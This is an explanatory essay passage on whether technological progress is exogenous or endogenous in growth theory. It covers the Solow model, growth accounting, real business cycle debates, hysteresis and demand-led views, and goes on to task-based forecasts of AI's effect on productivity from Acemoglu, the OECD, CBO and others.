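# Is Technological Progress Exogenous or Endogenous to the Economy? Neoclassical Growth Theory, Demand-Led Growth and Forecasts of AI

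## What "exogenous" and "endogenous" mean, and the four positions

Technological progress is improvement in what people can produce from a fixed amount of work and equipment, including new products, cheaper ways of making old ones and better ways of organising a workplace. Economists generally regard it as the main source of long-run growth in income per person, but they disagree about where it comes from. Robert Solow's 1956 growth model takes the pace of progress as given. Models that Paul Romer, Philippe Aghion, Peter Howitt and others built around 1990 derive it from paid research. Post-Keynesian economists, who hold that total spending shapes output in the long run as well as the short run, derive it largely from investment, sales and learning on the job. Forecasts of what AI will do to growth and employment rest on one or another of these accounts, though forecasters often don't state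 which.

### Output, productivity and demand

Output is the quantity of goods and services an economy produces, adjusted for changes in prices. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) defines labour productivity as output per hour worked. Total factor productivity (TFP) is the part of output that measured labour and capital together do not account for. In symbols, Y = A·f(K, L), where Y is output, K is capital such as machines and buildings, L is labour, and A is TFP.

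Suppose a building firm buys an excavator for a crew that used to dig by hand. Output per hour jumps, but TFP may not move, because the excavator counts as capital. If the crew then finds a better way to dig with the same machine and hours, both measures rise. TFP is only a rough guide to technology, since it includes every change in output that measured inputs don't explain. It also tends to drop in a slump, when firms keep machines and staff they are not fully using, even though their know-how hasn't declined. Anzoategui, Comin and colleagues (2019) therefore use a TFP series that corrects for idle capacity in *Endogenous Technology Adoption and R&D as Sources of Business Cycle Persistence*.

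Aggregate demand is total spending on an economy's output by households, firms, government and foreigners. Potential output is what the economy could sustain with normal use of its labour, capital and technology. *Real Potential Gross Domestic Product* (2026), an entry in the US Federal Reserve's public database, FRED, defines it as output "with a high rate of use" of capital and labour. When spending falls short, firms cut production and output drops below potential. Most economists accept this, but they disagree about whether a long shortfall also lowers potential output, an effect called hysteresis.

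Much of the argument depends on the difference between a higher level of output and a higher growth rate. If an economy grows one percentage point faster for ten years and then returns to its old growth rate, its level of output stays about 10 percent higher than it would have been. If the extra point of growth is permanent, the gap keeps widening. An economy that grows at 3 percent instead of 2 is about 63 percent larger after fifty years.

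*The Congressional Budget Office's Updated Projections*, from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, provides a current example. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which makes forecasts for the US Congress, expects output to grow by 1.8 percent a year through 2036, partly because of lower immigration. The US administration expects 3.0 percent, which over ten years would make the economy about 12 percent larger than the CBO's forecast implies.

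### What the two words describe

"Exogenous" and "endogenous" describe a variable's role in a model. CORE Econ's *Economic models* defines a variable as endogenous if the workings of the model determine its value, and exogenous if the modeller sets it. Its example is Thomas Malthus's account of population, in which living standards and population are endogenous because each affects the other within the model. The state of technology is exogenous. The economist chooses a level, works out the resulting population from the model, and can then raise the level to see what changes.

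A variable can be exogenous to a model without being exogenous to the economy. Ouliaris's *Economic Models* lists the weather and government spending among the inputs that a model need not explain. The weather's causes are mostly outside the economy, but government spending has economic causes, and a modeller takes it as given in order to study something else.

Solow made the same point about technology when critics complained that his model left the main factor in growth unexplained. In *Perspectives on Growth Theory*, Solow (1994) wrote that calling the rate of progress exogenous does not mean it is constant, erratic or mysterious. The rate may speed up or slow down for reasons that historians understand well afterwards. He thought no one could have meant to deny that innovation responds to economic motives, since firms spend money on it in the hope of profit and the patent system exists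 to encourage that hope. But he doubted whether economists knew enough about the process to write it into an equation.

Solow was also wary of equations that assume their conclusions. Suppose more research produces more innovations each year. If each innovation raises A by a fixed percentage, more research makes growth permanently faster, but if each adds a fixed amount to A, more research produces only a one-time jump. Solow did not know which assumption was better, and he remarked that adopting the more powerful assumption just assumes the more powerful conclusion. A model with endogenous technology can therefore depend on a guess about technology as much as a model with exogenous technology does.

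A model can make technology endogenous and still leave out spending, so the dispute has more than two sides. In the post-Keynesian paper *Three Principles for Demand-Led Growth*, Fazzari (2026) objects that Aghion and Howitt's research-based model places the source of growth entirely on the supply side, as Solow's does. Technology in that model responds to incentives, but the model leaves out economy-wide shortages of customers.

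### Invention, commercial use and spread

Some of the disagreement comes from treating technology as one thing. Somebody invents a technique, a firm turns it into something it can sell or use, and other firms adopt it over years or decades. These stages may well respond to different causes.

Invention seems the least tied to economic conditions. Solow thought that research probably contains an element exogenous to the economy, because fields open and close unpredictably and projects often end in findings that nobody had in mind at the start. Commercial use depends more obviously on expected profit. The spread of a technology depends on thousands of separate decisions by firms, which must find the money, train people and expect enough sales to make the change worthwhile. A more efficient jet engine does not raise an airline's productivity until the airline buys aircraft that use it. Some improvement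 comes from outside the laboratory, through small changes suggested by production workers, engineers and customers, which add up but do not appear in research budgets.

Anzoategui and colleagues provide some direct evidence on how technologies spread. They collected figures on 26 production technologies, 21 in Britain and five in the United States, that diffused at various times between 1947 and 2003, including tufted carpets, computer typesetting and CT scanners. For each one, they measured the growth rate of the ratio of firms that had adopted it to firms that had not, adjusting for the fact that technologies spread faster when they are new. When output per person was 1 percent above its trend, the ratio grew roughly 4 percentage points a year faster.

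That is a correlation, and a wave of good technology could in principle cause both the boom and the quick adoption. Still, it is hard to reconcile with the idea that technology simply arrives. In their estimated model of the US economy, slower adoption accounts for much of the productivity decline during and after the 2008 recession, while the slowdown that had begun around 2004 is mainly due to research becoming less effective. If that is right, a single theory of "technology" would not have fitted both episodes.

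### Two countries and one slump

The main accounts of technological progress fall into four positions, and a thought experiment shows how they differ. Two countries start a decade with the same workforce, the same equipment and access to the same science. Spending grows steadily in one country, while in the other it collapses and unemployment stays high for all ten years. The table gives each position's prediction of how the slump country's technology compares with the other country's at the end of the decade.

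| Position | What sets the pace of technology | The slump country's technology after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Given technology | Something outside the model | The same as its neighbour's |
| Research-driven growth | The people and money in research | The same, unless research itself shrank |
| Research with hysteresis | Research and adoption, both of which slumps can disturb | Usually lower; growth then recovers |
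| Demand-led growth | Investment, sales and learning on the job | Lower; later growth depends on later spending |

Solow's model is the standard model that takes technology as given, and most official forecasting is based on it. Mankiw, Romer and Weil (1992), in *A Contribution to the Empirics of Economic Growth*, a well-known test of the model on international data, assume that technology improves at the same rate everywhere because the advance of knowledge "is not country-specific". They let the starting level of technology differ between countries for reasons such as climate, resources and institutions. On this view, the slump country ends the decade poorer because it has invested less, which leaves its workers with less equipment and lower labour productivity. But A is the same in both countries, so the slump country returns to its old path as investment recovers.

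CBO similarly projects potential output with a "Solow-type growth model", using estimates of the labour force, capital and potential TFP, and projects actual output with a separate model (CBO, 2025).

Romer, Aghion and Howitt are the main economists behind theories of research-driven growth. Their basic models assume that everyone who wants work has it, so they cannot produce a slump caused by weak spending. In these models, the effect of such a slump on technology therefore depends on what happens to the laboratories. If they keep their staff, the slump does not affect technological progress. If half of them close, progress slows, and it may slow in both countries because they share their science. In Solow's model, closing laboratories has no effect.

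In the position that allows for hysteresis, research still drives technological progress, but a slump can damage that research. Many mainstream macroeconomists who studied the aftermath of 2008 hold this view, including Diego Comin and Mark Gertler, who co-wrote the study of the 26 technologies. *Hysteresis and Business Cycles* (Cerra, Fatás and Saxena, 2020) reviews this literature. The usual mechanism is that firms short of cash and customers cut research, postpone buying new equipment and lay off people who would have learned by working.

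In a made-up example, technology starts at 100 in both countries and grows by 2 percent a year in the steady country and 1 percent in the slump country. After ten years it has reached about 122 in the steady country and 110 in the slump country, which is 9 percent lower. If both then grow at 2 percent, the slump country has its old growth rate back but stays 9 percent behind.

Whether the gap is permanent depends on which stage the slump disturbed. If firms only put off adopting known techniques, a backlog builds up. In the models that Cerra and colleagues describe, adoption depends partly on the size of that backlog, so the slump country can catch up, though perhaps slowly. Skills that workers never acquired are harder to recover. In one of the learning models in the review, the loss is permanent if skills carry over fully from one period to the next, and fades if they do not.

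Economists disagree even about the direction of the effect. Some in the same tradition think recessions can be cleansing, because weak firms close and idle resources move into research. If they are right, the country that had the slump could end the decade ahead.

The demand-led position began with the Cambridge economist Nicholas Kaldor, and Steven Fazzari is one of its current defenders. On this view too, the slump country will have fallen behind after ten years, because firms improve faster when tight labour markets push them to save labour and high sales give them cash and practice. But in the other positions, full employment is the economy's normal state, and falling prices or lower interest rates eventually restore it. Fazzari argues that neither does so reliably and that unemployment can stay high indefinitely, so the slump could last longer than ten years.

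If spending stays weak and technology grows at 1 percent for a second decade, the gap in the invented example widens from 9 to about 18 percent. If spending returns to its old growth rate but stays below its old path, technology adapts to the lower path. If spending grows fast enough to return to its old path, technology should rise with it until the economy runs out of workers to hire.

The historical evidence is hard to interpret. US productivity growth slowed several years before the 2008 crisis, so the weak decade after the crisis could reflect bad luck with technology. The statistical method can also have the answer built into its assumptions. A standard technique that Olivier Blanchard and Danny Quah introduced in 1989 separates supply disturbances from demand disturbances by assuming that only supply disturbances have a lasting effect on output. As Cerra and colleagues point out, that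 assumption fails if hysteresis exists, so the technique cannot be used to test for it.

### What this means for an AI forecast

A forecaster who treats technology as given has to estimate the effect of AI outside the growth model and then add it to the forecast. CBO (2026) counts the adoption of generative AI among the supports for US growth in 2027 and 2028, and AEI puts CBO's allowance for AI at 0.1 percentage point of productivity growth a year from 2026 to 2036. That adds up to about 1 percent more output by 2036, which may be a good estimate.

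On the research account, the same technology could matter far more, because AI might do research as well as office work and would then change the growth rate itself. Under hysteresis, the timing of the next recession matters, since a bad one could delay adoption for years even if laboratories kept improving their systems. In Fazzari's simple demand-led model, a burst of technology without extra growth in spending does not change output growth in the long run and raises unemployment.

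## Technology as given: the Solow model and the unexplained residual

The Australian economist Trevor Swan published the essentials of the same growth model in 1956, the year of Solow's paper. *Trevor Swan and the Neoclassical Growth Model* (Dimand and Spencer, 2009) quotes a speech in which Solow pointed this out. Because of Swan's work, economists often call the model Solow–Swan.

Solow was trying to fix a problem in the work of Roy Harrod and Evsey Domar. In their models, steady growth requires the saving rate to equal the capital-output ratio (the capital needed for each unit of yearly output) multiplied by the growth rate of the labour force. If the ratio is 3 and the labour force grows by 2 percent a year, people must save exactly 6 percent of income, after allowing for wear and tear. If they save less, there are too few machines for all the workers and unemployment keeps growing. If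 they save more, labour runs short and machines stand idle. Harrod and Domar treated all three numbers as constants with separate causes, so steady growth would happen only by chance. In his Nobel lecture, *Growth Theory and After*, Solow (1987) remarked that a Martian who had read this literature would expect to find only the wreckage of capitalism on Earth.

In *A Contribution to the Theory of Economic Growth* (1956), Solow traced the instability of growth in the Harrod–Domar model to its assumption that firms cannot substitute machines for workers. He dropped that assumption and kept the rest of the model.

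### The model step by step

In its usual modern form, the model begins with an equation for output:

Y = K^a (AL)^(1−a)

Y, K and L are again output, capital and labour (here the number of workers), and A is the level of technology. The number a lies between 0 and 1 and measures how strongly output responds to capital. With a = 1/3, doubling the machines but not the workers raises output by only 26 percent, because each extra machine adds less than the one before. Doubling capital and labour together doubles output.

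A multiplies labour here, so AL is the workforce counted in "effective workers". A therefore differs slightly from TFP, which equals A^(1−a) in this equation. If a = 1/3 and A grows by 1.5 percent a year, TFP grows by 1 percent.

People save a constant fraction s of output, and their saving becomes new capital. A fraction d of the capital stock wears out each year, so capital changes by sY − dK. (Solow measured output after depreciation in his own paper, so d does not appear there.) The labour force grows at rate n and technology at rate g, and both rates come from outside the model.

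Let k stand for capital per effective worker, K/(AL). It changes according to

change in k = s·k^a − (n + g + d)·k

The first term is investment per effective worker. The second is the investment needed just to keep k where it is, since some machines wear out and the number of effective workers to equip keeps rising. When k is low, investment exceeds this requirement and k rises. But the requirement grows in proportion to k while investment grows more slowly, so eventually the two are equal. If k starts too high, it falls for the same reason. An economy with any capital at all therefore ends up at the steady state

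k* = (s / (n + g + d))^(1/(1−a))

There, output per worker is

Y/L = A · (s / (n + g + d))^(a/(1−a))

Everything in this expression except A is constant, so output per worker grows at the same rate as A. Living standards rise by 2 percent a year if g is 2 percent and stop rising if g is zero. The model does not explain why g takes one value rather than another.

### What more saving does

If a country with a = 1/3 raises its saving rate from 20 to 25 percent of output, the exponent a/(1−a) is 1/2, so steady-state output per worker rises by a factor of (25/20)^(1/2), or about 1.12. The other parameters affect only how long the adjustment takes. The table assumes 1 percent labour force growth, 2 percent technology growth and 5 percent depreciation.

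| Years after the rise in saving | Output per worker, compared with the old path | Growth of output per worker, percent a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | the same | 2.7 |
| 13 | 6 percent higher | 2.3 |
| 25 | 9 percent higher | 2.1 |
| 50 | 11 percent higher | 2.04 |
| Eventually | 12 percent higher | 2.0 |

The extra saving also lowers consumption by about 6 percent at the start, and consumption takes some fifteen years to regain its old path. In the Harrod–Domar model, by contrast, a country with surplus labour could raise its growth rate permanently by saving more, and Solow recalled that some writers on economic development recommended this.

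Whether growth returns to its old rate depends on how quickly the benefits of extra capital run out. Solow showed this in 1956 with another production function, Y = (b√K + √L)², in which machines substitute for workers so easily that each unit of capital yields at least b² units of output, however many machines there are. If s·b² is greater than n, capital outgrows the workforce forever, and output per worker rises without limit even though technology stands still. This cannot happen with the standard equation. The claim that long-run growth comes only from A therefore depends partly on how hard it is to replace people with machines.

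### Growth accounting and the measure of ignorance

Because the model does not explain A, economists have to measure it indirectly. They use a method called growth accounting, which rests on the equation

growth of Y = a × growth of K + (1 − a) × growth of L + growth of TFP

Statisticians can estimate the growth of output, capital and hours worked. To find a, Solow assumed that competitive markets pay each input what it adds to output, so that a equals capital owners' share of national income. TFP growth is the output growth that remains after subtracting the contributions of capital and hours, so economists call it the Solow residual. If output and capital per hour both grow by 2 percent a year and a = 1/3, capital accounts for 0.67 percentage points of the growth in output per hour and the residual is 1.33.

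Solow applied the method to the United States in 1957. Output per hour had doubled between 1909 and 1949. He attributed about seven-eighths of the increase to "technical change in the broadest sense" and one-eighth to more capital per hour, a smaller share for capital than he had expected.

Abramovitz (1956), in *Resource and Output Trends in the United States Since 1870*, had already found much the same over a longer period. Between 1869–78 and 1944–53, net output per person roughly quadrupled. Capital per person tripled, but hours worked per person fell slightly, and he gave labour about three times the weight of capital because it earned about three times as much. Combined input of labour and capital per person therefore rose by only 14 percent, so productivity, or output per unit of input, must have risen by about 250 percent. With weights based on the 1870s instead of the 1920s, input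 per person rose by 44 percent and productivity by 175 percent, so productivity still accounted for most of the growth.

Abramovitz called productivity's large share "some sort of measure of our ignorance" about the causes of growth, since economists knew little about why productivity rises. He also thought his calculation exaggerated that share. His count of hours ignored the shift from teenagers and old men towards workers in their most productive years, and his count of capital left out spending on education, health and research. He suggested that a larger economy might also be more productive because it allows more specialisation. In that case, growth in labour and capital caused some of what he had attributed to productivity.

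Later researchers split the residual into parts. In his Nobel lecture, Solow reported Edward Denison's estimates for US business output, excluding housing. This output grew by 3.1 percent a year from 1929 to 1982. Denison attributed 25 percent of the growth to more labour, 16 percent to better education, 12 percent to capital, 11 percent to workers moving into more productive industries, 11 percent to economies of scale and 34 percent to the growth of knowledge. These shares add up to 109 percent because other influences reduced growth. Knowledge accounted for 64 percent of growth in output per person employed, and education for 30 percent. The growth of knowledge was therefore the largest item, and Denison still measured it as a remainder.

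Growth accounting does not show what causes growth. On the Solow model's steady growth path, capital per worker grows only because technology does, yet growth accounting credits capital with a third of the growth in output per worker. It can also give capital too little credit, if new techniques come built into new machines. Kaldor therefore rejected the split between capital and technology altogether. Solow took the point seriously and by 1958 had built a model in which new technology reaches production only through new equipment, but Denison concluded that the idea did not help to explain the data.

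In the 1987 lecture, Solow cited new evidence in its favour. Edward Wolff had studied seven rich countries from 1880 to 1979 and found that TFP grew much faster in those with faster investment. Solow liked the explanation that these countries were putting a common stock of inventions to use sooner. But he admitted that technically progressive countries might simply be more profitable places to invest, or that enterprising business conditions might cause both faster investment and faster technical progress.

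A harsher criticism starts from the national accounts, which define output as the sum of wages and profits. The residual then equals, by arithmetic alone, a weighted average of the growth in real wages and in the rate of profit, whether or not an economy-wide production function exists. A good fit to the data is therefore weak evidence for the function. Solow himself had doubts about such functions, but he thought macroeconomics could not do without relationships between totals. He asked readers to treat the results as a qualitative truth with rough orders of magnitude, which seems about right. The figures are good evidence that counting machines and hours leaves most of the growth unexplained, but they do little to show that something called technology would have grown at the same rate whatever else had happened.

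### Technology shocks

Denison smoothed out the business cycle before measuring the residual. In the 1980s other economists became interested in the residual's short-run movements. In *Time to Build and Aggregate Fluctuations*, Kydland and Prescott (1982) modified the growth model to explain fluctuations in the postwar US economy. Their approach became known as real business cycle theory, "real" because money plays no essential part in it.

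In these models A rises unevenly because a random "technology shock" hits it in every period. When A is temporarily high, an hour of work produces more and pays more, so households choose to work longer hours and invest part of the extra output. When A is low, they work less. Investment carries the effect into later periods, since new equipment takes time to build and then lasts for years. A recession is thus people's best response to a series of bad technology shocks, and weak spending is one of its results.

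Prescott (1986), in *Theory Ahead of Business Cycle Measurement*, explained how he tested the idea. He chose the model's parameters to fit long-run growth, set the size and persistence of the shocks to match measured changes in US technology since the Korean War, and checked whether the simulated economy fluctuated like the real one. It did, with output swings of about the right size and investment about six times as volatile as consumption. Prescott had been sure that the model would fail without some account of payments and credit.

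Summers (1986), in *Some Skeptical Observations on Real Business Cycle Theory*, complained that real business cycle theories deny things that everyone involved in day-to-day forecasting believes, and asked which shocks had caused the postwar recessions. Prescott (1986), in *Response to a Skeptic*, answered that a few large shocks were not needed, because small ones in every period can add up to a cycle. He claimed that technology shocks accounted for more than half of postwar fluctuations, with a best estimate near 75 percent, but he did not claim that they explained the Great Depression. Aiyagari (1994), in *On the Contribution of Technology Shocks to Business Cycles*, noted that several economists had since proposed much lower figures.

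Solow disliked this use of his model. He could not imagine technology shocks large enough from one quarter or year to the next to cause booms and recessions. But he conceded that Prescott's account was very hard to refute, and added that rival models inconsistent with it were just as hard.

The most damaging objection is that the shocks are mismeasured, because measured TFP drops when firms have idle staff and machines. Suppose a car plant loses a tenth of its orders but keeps all its staff, since hiring and training replacements later would be expensive. Its measured TFP falls by 10 percent, and an economist who uses that figure in a real business cycle model mistakes a fall in demand for a technology shock.

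Whether this happens on a large scale depends on how prices behave. Robert Hall had pointed out that, with perfect competition and fully flexible prices, keeping spare staff ("labour hoarding") would not by itself make the Solow residual follow the business cycle. Rotemberg and Summers, in *Labor Hoarding, Inflexible Prices, and Procyclical Productivity*, showed that a small departure from those conditions is enough. If firms have to set prices slightly before they know demand, how closely productivity follows the cycle depends mainly on how much labour they hoard. Braun and Evans (1991), in *Seasonal Solow residuals and Christmas*, used the holiday season, when changes in the residual are hard to interpret as invention, to argue for labour hoarding and increasing returns.

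Defenders of the residual can reply that economists can correct it. Hours per worker tend to rise when firms work their staff and machines harder in a boom, so researchers can use hours to estimate the change in intensity and subtract it from measured TFP. In the car plant, a correct estimate would reduce the 10 percent fall to zero. Anzoategui and colleagues use a TFP series with this kind of adjustment.

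This correction handles the measurement problem well, but it weakens the real business cycle argument, because the more of the residual's movement idle capacity explains, the smaller the remaining technology shocks. The corrected series may still depend on demand. If the car plant also put off installing better robots because orders were weak, its technology really would be worse, and adjusting for idle staff wouldn't remove that effect.

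### Where demand drops out

The Solow model leaves out demand in two places, one of which is the equation for capital, where all saving becomes investment. Businesses make no separate decision about whether new machines are worth buying. The historians of economic thought Boianovsky and Hoover point out that Solow's saving function is more naturally an investment function, and that the two coincide only because he assumes continuous full employment.

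Solow also assumes full employment. He uses the same symbol, L, for the people who want work and the people who have it, which he says means "full employment is perpetually maintained". Wages adjust until firms hire everyone, and the return on capital adjusts until they use every machine. Each period, the available workers and machines determine output, output determines saving, and saving determines next period's machines. Output does not depend on whether firms can sell what they produce.

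In the saving example, households that start to save 25 percent of their income instead of 20 buy less. In the model, investment immediately rises by the same amount, so total spending does not change. In an economy where firms base investment on their sales, the drop in consumer spending could lead them to invest less. Income would then fall, households might end up saving no more than before, and the 12 percent gain would not occur. Solow noted in his Nobel lecture that a plan to double saving will not double actual saving unless something also takes care of investment.

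In the closing section of his 1956 paper, Solow described the model as "full employment economics" and acknowledged that the problems it set aside may matter in the long run. He briefly considered what would happen if wages could not fall. Firms would then hire only as fast as the capital stock grew, and unemployment would rise whenever the labour force grew faster. He thought a model without money could not properly handle a case in which people prefer holding cash to investing. In 1987, he said he had paid too little attention to effective demand.

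The best defence of the simplification is that demand matters mainly over a few years and supply over decades. Prescott mentions swings in output of as much as 10 percent within a couple of years. A fall of that size is a severe recession, but Abramovitz's figures show output per person quadrupling in 75 years, and a 10 percent slump in the final decade would still have left it at 3.6 times its starting level. Solow also wrote that maintaining full employment might take deliberate tax, spending and monetary policy, so his model can be read as describing an economy in which such policy works.

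The model also implies that economies recover from lost investment. With the parameters used in the table, halving investment for two and a half years would leave the capital stock about 10 percent smaller than it would otherwise have been. Once full employment returned, output would be about 3.5 percent below its old path, and half of that gap would close in roughly thirteen years.

This defence works only if a slump does not affect A, and by 1987 Solow doubted this. The high unemployment in Europe since 1979 had convinced him that a long slump affects the path to which the economy later returns. He expected the new path to depend on how much firms had invested during the slump and how long people had been out of work. He added that if technological change is endogenous, even the level of technology may be different. Such a lasting effect is called hysteresis, and the equation for k has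 no mechanism for making up a loss in A.

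## AI forecasts that take the technology as given

Most published forecasts of AI's effect on productivity take the technology as given, as Solow did. Growth accounting measures TFP only after the fact, and firms have just begun to use AI, so economists have to estimate its effect on TFP in advance from evidence about particular kinds of work. They usually do this with the task-based method.

### From one task to the whole economy

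The method divides all production into tasks, such as drafting a letter, checking an invoice or laying a brick. AI can take over a task or help a person do it faster, and either way the task costs less. The forecaster needs the share of tasks that AI can do, the share of those tasks for which firms will find AI profitable, and the average cost saving.

Hulten's theorem, which the economist Charles Hulten proved in 1978, turns these numbers into a figure for the whole economy. In a competitive economy, a small improvement in one activity raises TFP by the size of the improvement multiplied by the activity's weight in GDP. For tasks, this becomes

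gain in TFP = sum over all tasks of (the task's share of GDP × the cost saving in that task)

Suppose answering customers' questions costs 2 percent of GDP and AI makes it 10 percent cheaper. Firms can then release workers and equipment worth 0.2 percent of GDP. If competitive markets pay each input what it adds to output, as Solow assumed, those inputs will produce about 0.2 percent of GDP elsewhere. That is the gain in TFP, and a forecaster can estimate it without knowing where the workers and machines go.

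But if the former customer service staff stay unemployed, their employer saves money while the economy produces nothing extra. The task-based method therefore relies on full employment as much as the Solow model does.

The theorem is exact only for small changes. Suppose AI eliminated the cost of a task that makes up 5 percent of total costs, and firms could not substitute that task for others. Output would rise by about 5.3 percent, and further improvement in AI at that task would add nothing. Large gains therefore depend on AI spreading to more tasks.

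### Acemoglu's estimate

Daron Acemoglu (2024), an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made the best-known estimate of this kind in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*. The estimate covers the United States over ten years, and he took its inputs from other researchers' work.

For the share of tasks that AI can do, he used ratings that Tyna Eloundou and colleagues made with help from the AI model GPT-4. Weighting each occupation by its share of US wages, he found that AI could affect 20 percent of labour tasks. For profitability, he used a study of computer vision (AI that interprets images) by Maja Svanberg and colleagues, who estimated that AI would be worth its cost in 23 percent of the vision tasks it could do. Multiplying the two shares gives 4.6 percent of all tasks.

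For the saving, he averaged the results of two studies of people working with AI, which gave a 27 percent cut in labour costs. Tasks also use equipment, so he converted this into a saving of 14.4 percent in total costs. The estimate is then

0.20 × 0.23 × 0.144 = 0.0066

or a rise in TFP of 0.66 percent over ten years, which is less than 0.07 percentage points a year. This is the figure in the published version. The draft of April 2024 put the cost saving slightly higher and arrived at 0.71 percent, which people still often quote.

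GDP rises by more than TFP because higher productivity makes new equipment more worthwhile, as in the Solow model. Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise GDP by 0.93 to 1.16 percent over ten years, or by up to about 1.5 percent if it prompts as much investment as earlier automation did. He noted that the additional investment comes out of consumption, so people gain less than the full rise in GDP.

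He thought even 0.66 percent was probably too high. The studies behind the 27 percent figure covered work where it is easy to tell whether the result is good. AI should help less with work such as diagnosing an unusual illness, where success depends on context and has no clear measure. He guessed that at most 73 percent of the affected tasks are of the easy kind and that gains in the hard ones are a quarter as large, which lowers the estimate to 0.53 percent.

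The weakest input is probably the 23 percent, since Acemoglu applied a figure for computer vision to every kind of AI. He also left out productivity gains from better performance in tasks that machines already do. He discussed new tasks that AI might create but did not include them in the main estimate, partly because some of them, such as making deepfakes, do harm. He set aside the possibility that AI will change how science works because he thought large advances of that sort unlikely within ten years.

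### Same method, different inputs

The economist Tom Cunningham collected fourteen forecasts and their assumptions in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025). The forecasts of extra growth range from Acemoglu's 0.07 percentage points a year to 30 points a year. Economists made most of the forecasts below in 2024, before much of the evidence on how firms use AI existed.

| Forecast | Assumption that sets it apart | Extra growth, percentage points a year |
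|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu (2024) | 4.6 percent of tasks, 14.4 percent saving | Under 0.07 (TFP) |
| Penn Wharton (2025) | About 10 percent of GDP affected | 0.15 (productivity and GDP) |
| OECD (2024) | 30 percent saving in each task | 0.25–0.6 (TFP) |
| Aghion and Bunel (2024) | Another reading of the evidence on each input | 0.68 (TFP) |
| OECD (2025) | At the top of the range, fast adoption and better AI | 0.4–1.3 (labour productivity) |
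| BIS (2024) | The gain itself | 1.5 (productivity) |

The forecasts differ partly because some are for TFP growth and others are for growth in labour productivity, or output per hour. On the Solow model's steady path, each extra point of TFP growth means about 1.5 extra points of labour productivity growth. This is why *Miracle or Myth* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2024), a paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), gives both 0.25–0.6 points for TFP and 0.4–0.9 points for labour productivity.

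The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a forecasting group at the University of Pennsylvania, kept Acemoglu's 23 percent but counted much more work as exposed to AI. It classed a job as exposed if AI could automate at least half its tasks, which was true of 42 percent of jobs. This broader exposure is enough to explain most of the difference between the group's forecast of a 1.5 percent gain by 2035 and Acemoglu's 0.66 percent. The group also assumed that labour cost savings would rise from 25 percent to 40 percent over several decades.

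Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel applied Acemoglu's formula with their own reading of the studies and got a result ten times as high. Wider adoption alone can't account for the difference, because even if firms used AI in every task on Acemoglu's list, his formula would give only 2.9 percent over ten years, while Aghion and Bunel's median implies about 7 percent. To reach 7 percent, AI would have to be able to do far more than 20 percent of tasks, or save much more on each. Aghion and Bunel also made estimates by assuming that AI would match earlier technologies. A boost like that of electricity in Europe in the 1920s would add 1.3 points a year, and one like that of computers in the United States around 2000 would add 0.8.

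An earlier forecast, made in 2023 by Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek, uses nearly the same arithmetic with much larger inputs. They assumed that AI makes people who do cognitive work 30 percent more productive and that such work makes up 60 percent of the economy, which gives an 18 percent gain. This is 27 times Acemoglu's estimate, because they assumed that AI affects 13 times as much of the economy and saves twice as much where it does.

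The OECD's 30 percent saving in each task is about twice Acemoglu's figure. The OECD economists also allowed for links between industries. When AI makes accounting cheaper, for example, every firm that buys accounting services gains. An effect that economists associate with William Baumol works in the opposite direction. Industries where productivity grows slowly tend to take up a rising share of spending, which holds down average productivity growth.

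The follow-up study *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2025) is the best evidence of which assumptions matter most, because it changes the assumptions while keeping the method the same. In its main comparison, quoted in the Conversable Economist blog post *AI and Future Growth* (2026), AI adds 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth if adoption is slow, and as much as 1.3 points if AI spreads as quickly as mobile phones did and can also do more. Labour productivity in the G7 countries grew by only 0.6 percent a year from 2014 to 2023, so a gain of 1.3 points would roughly triple the rate. Countries with large finance and technology industries, such as the United States and Britain, gain most.

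To study how an AI boom would affect output and inflation, economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, assumed that AI would add 1.5 percentage points to annual productivity growth for ten years. They took this figure from optimistic 2023 forecasts and did not estimate it themselves, so their results are not evidence that AI will raise productivity by that much. In their model, GDP is almost 30 percent higher at the end of the decade. The extra productivity growth compounds to only about 16 percent, and the rest comes from the investment it sets off and from links between industries.

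Even the time period is an assumption. Florian Misch and colleagues at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) used almost the same three inputs as Acemoglu in a forecast for Europe and also got a gain of about 1 percent, but they expected it within five years rather than ten. Halving the period doubles the annual figure without any change in what AI can do.

### The official figures at the end of 2026

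The newest official estimate is lower than the OECD's 2025 range. On 4 December 2026 the organisation estimated that AI could add 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points to annual productivity growth if people use it more widely and intensively, according to Xinhua's *Global economic growth projected at 3.2 pct in 2026* (2026). Fewer than 10 percent of people use it every day at work, and most firms that have adopted it have not yet reorganised their work around it. In Radiocor's *Ocse*, an Italian news report, the OECD's chief economist, Stefano Scarpetta, said that the estimate covers a decade and depends on how widely AI spreads among firms, industries and countries. Both news reports give the figure only for "productivity". It is close to the OECD's 2024 estimate if it refers to TFP, but if it refers to labour productivity, the OECD has become more cautious.

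CBO is even more cautious. It adds 0.1 percentage points a year for AI, which is close to Acemoglu's figure once investment is included. It also expects an ageing population to slow the growth of the workforce, so it does not forecast faster total growth, even with AI.

AI also enters the official forecasts as spending. The OECD credits the worldwide boom in AI investment with supporting growth in 2026. Kurtenbach (2026), in *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*, reports that the IMF's forecast of 2.3 percent US growth in both 2026 and 2027 rests partly on the assumption that the boom in demand for AI will moderate. Building a data centre adds to GDP whether or not the centre later makes anyone more productive, so growth in 2026 is a poor guide to whether the task-based estimates are right.

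### Asking people instead

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed five groups of people between October 2025 and February 2026. They asked separately how good AI will become and what AI of a given quality will do to the economy, two questions that every forecast in the table mixes together. The final sample had 69 economists, 27 people who work at AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 "superforecasters" (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average, and the researchers paid every participant.

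Respondents read scenarios describing what AI might be able to do by 2030. Under "slow" progress, AI handles half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. Under "moderate" progress, it handles nearly all such jobs that take five days. Under "rapid" progress, it surpasses people in most cognitive and physical tasks, and robots can work in any home or factory. An ability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as a person. The scenarios describe only AI's abilities, so respondents had to judge how quickly firms would use them. They gave each scenario a probability and then forecast the economy twice, once based on everything they believed and once assuming that a given scenario had come true.

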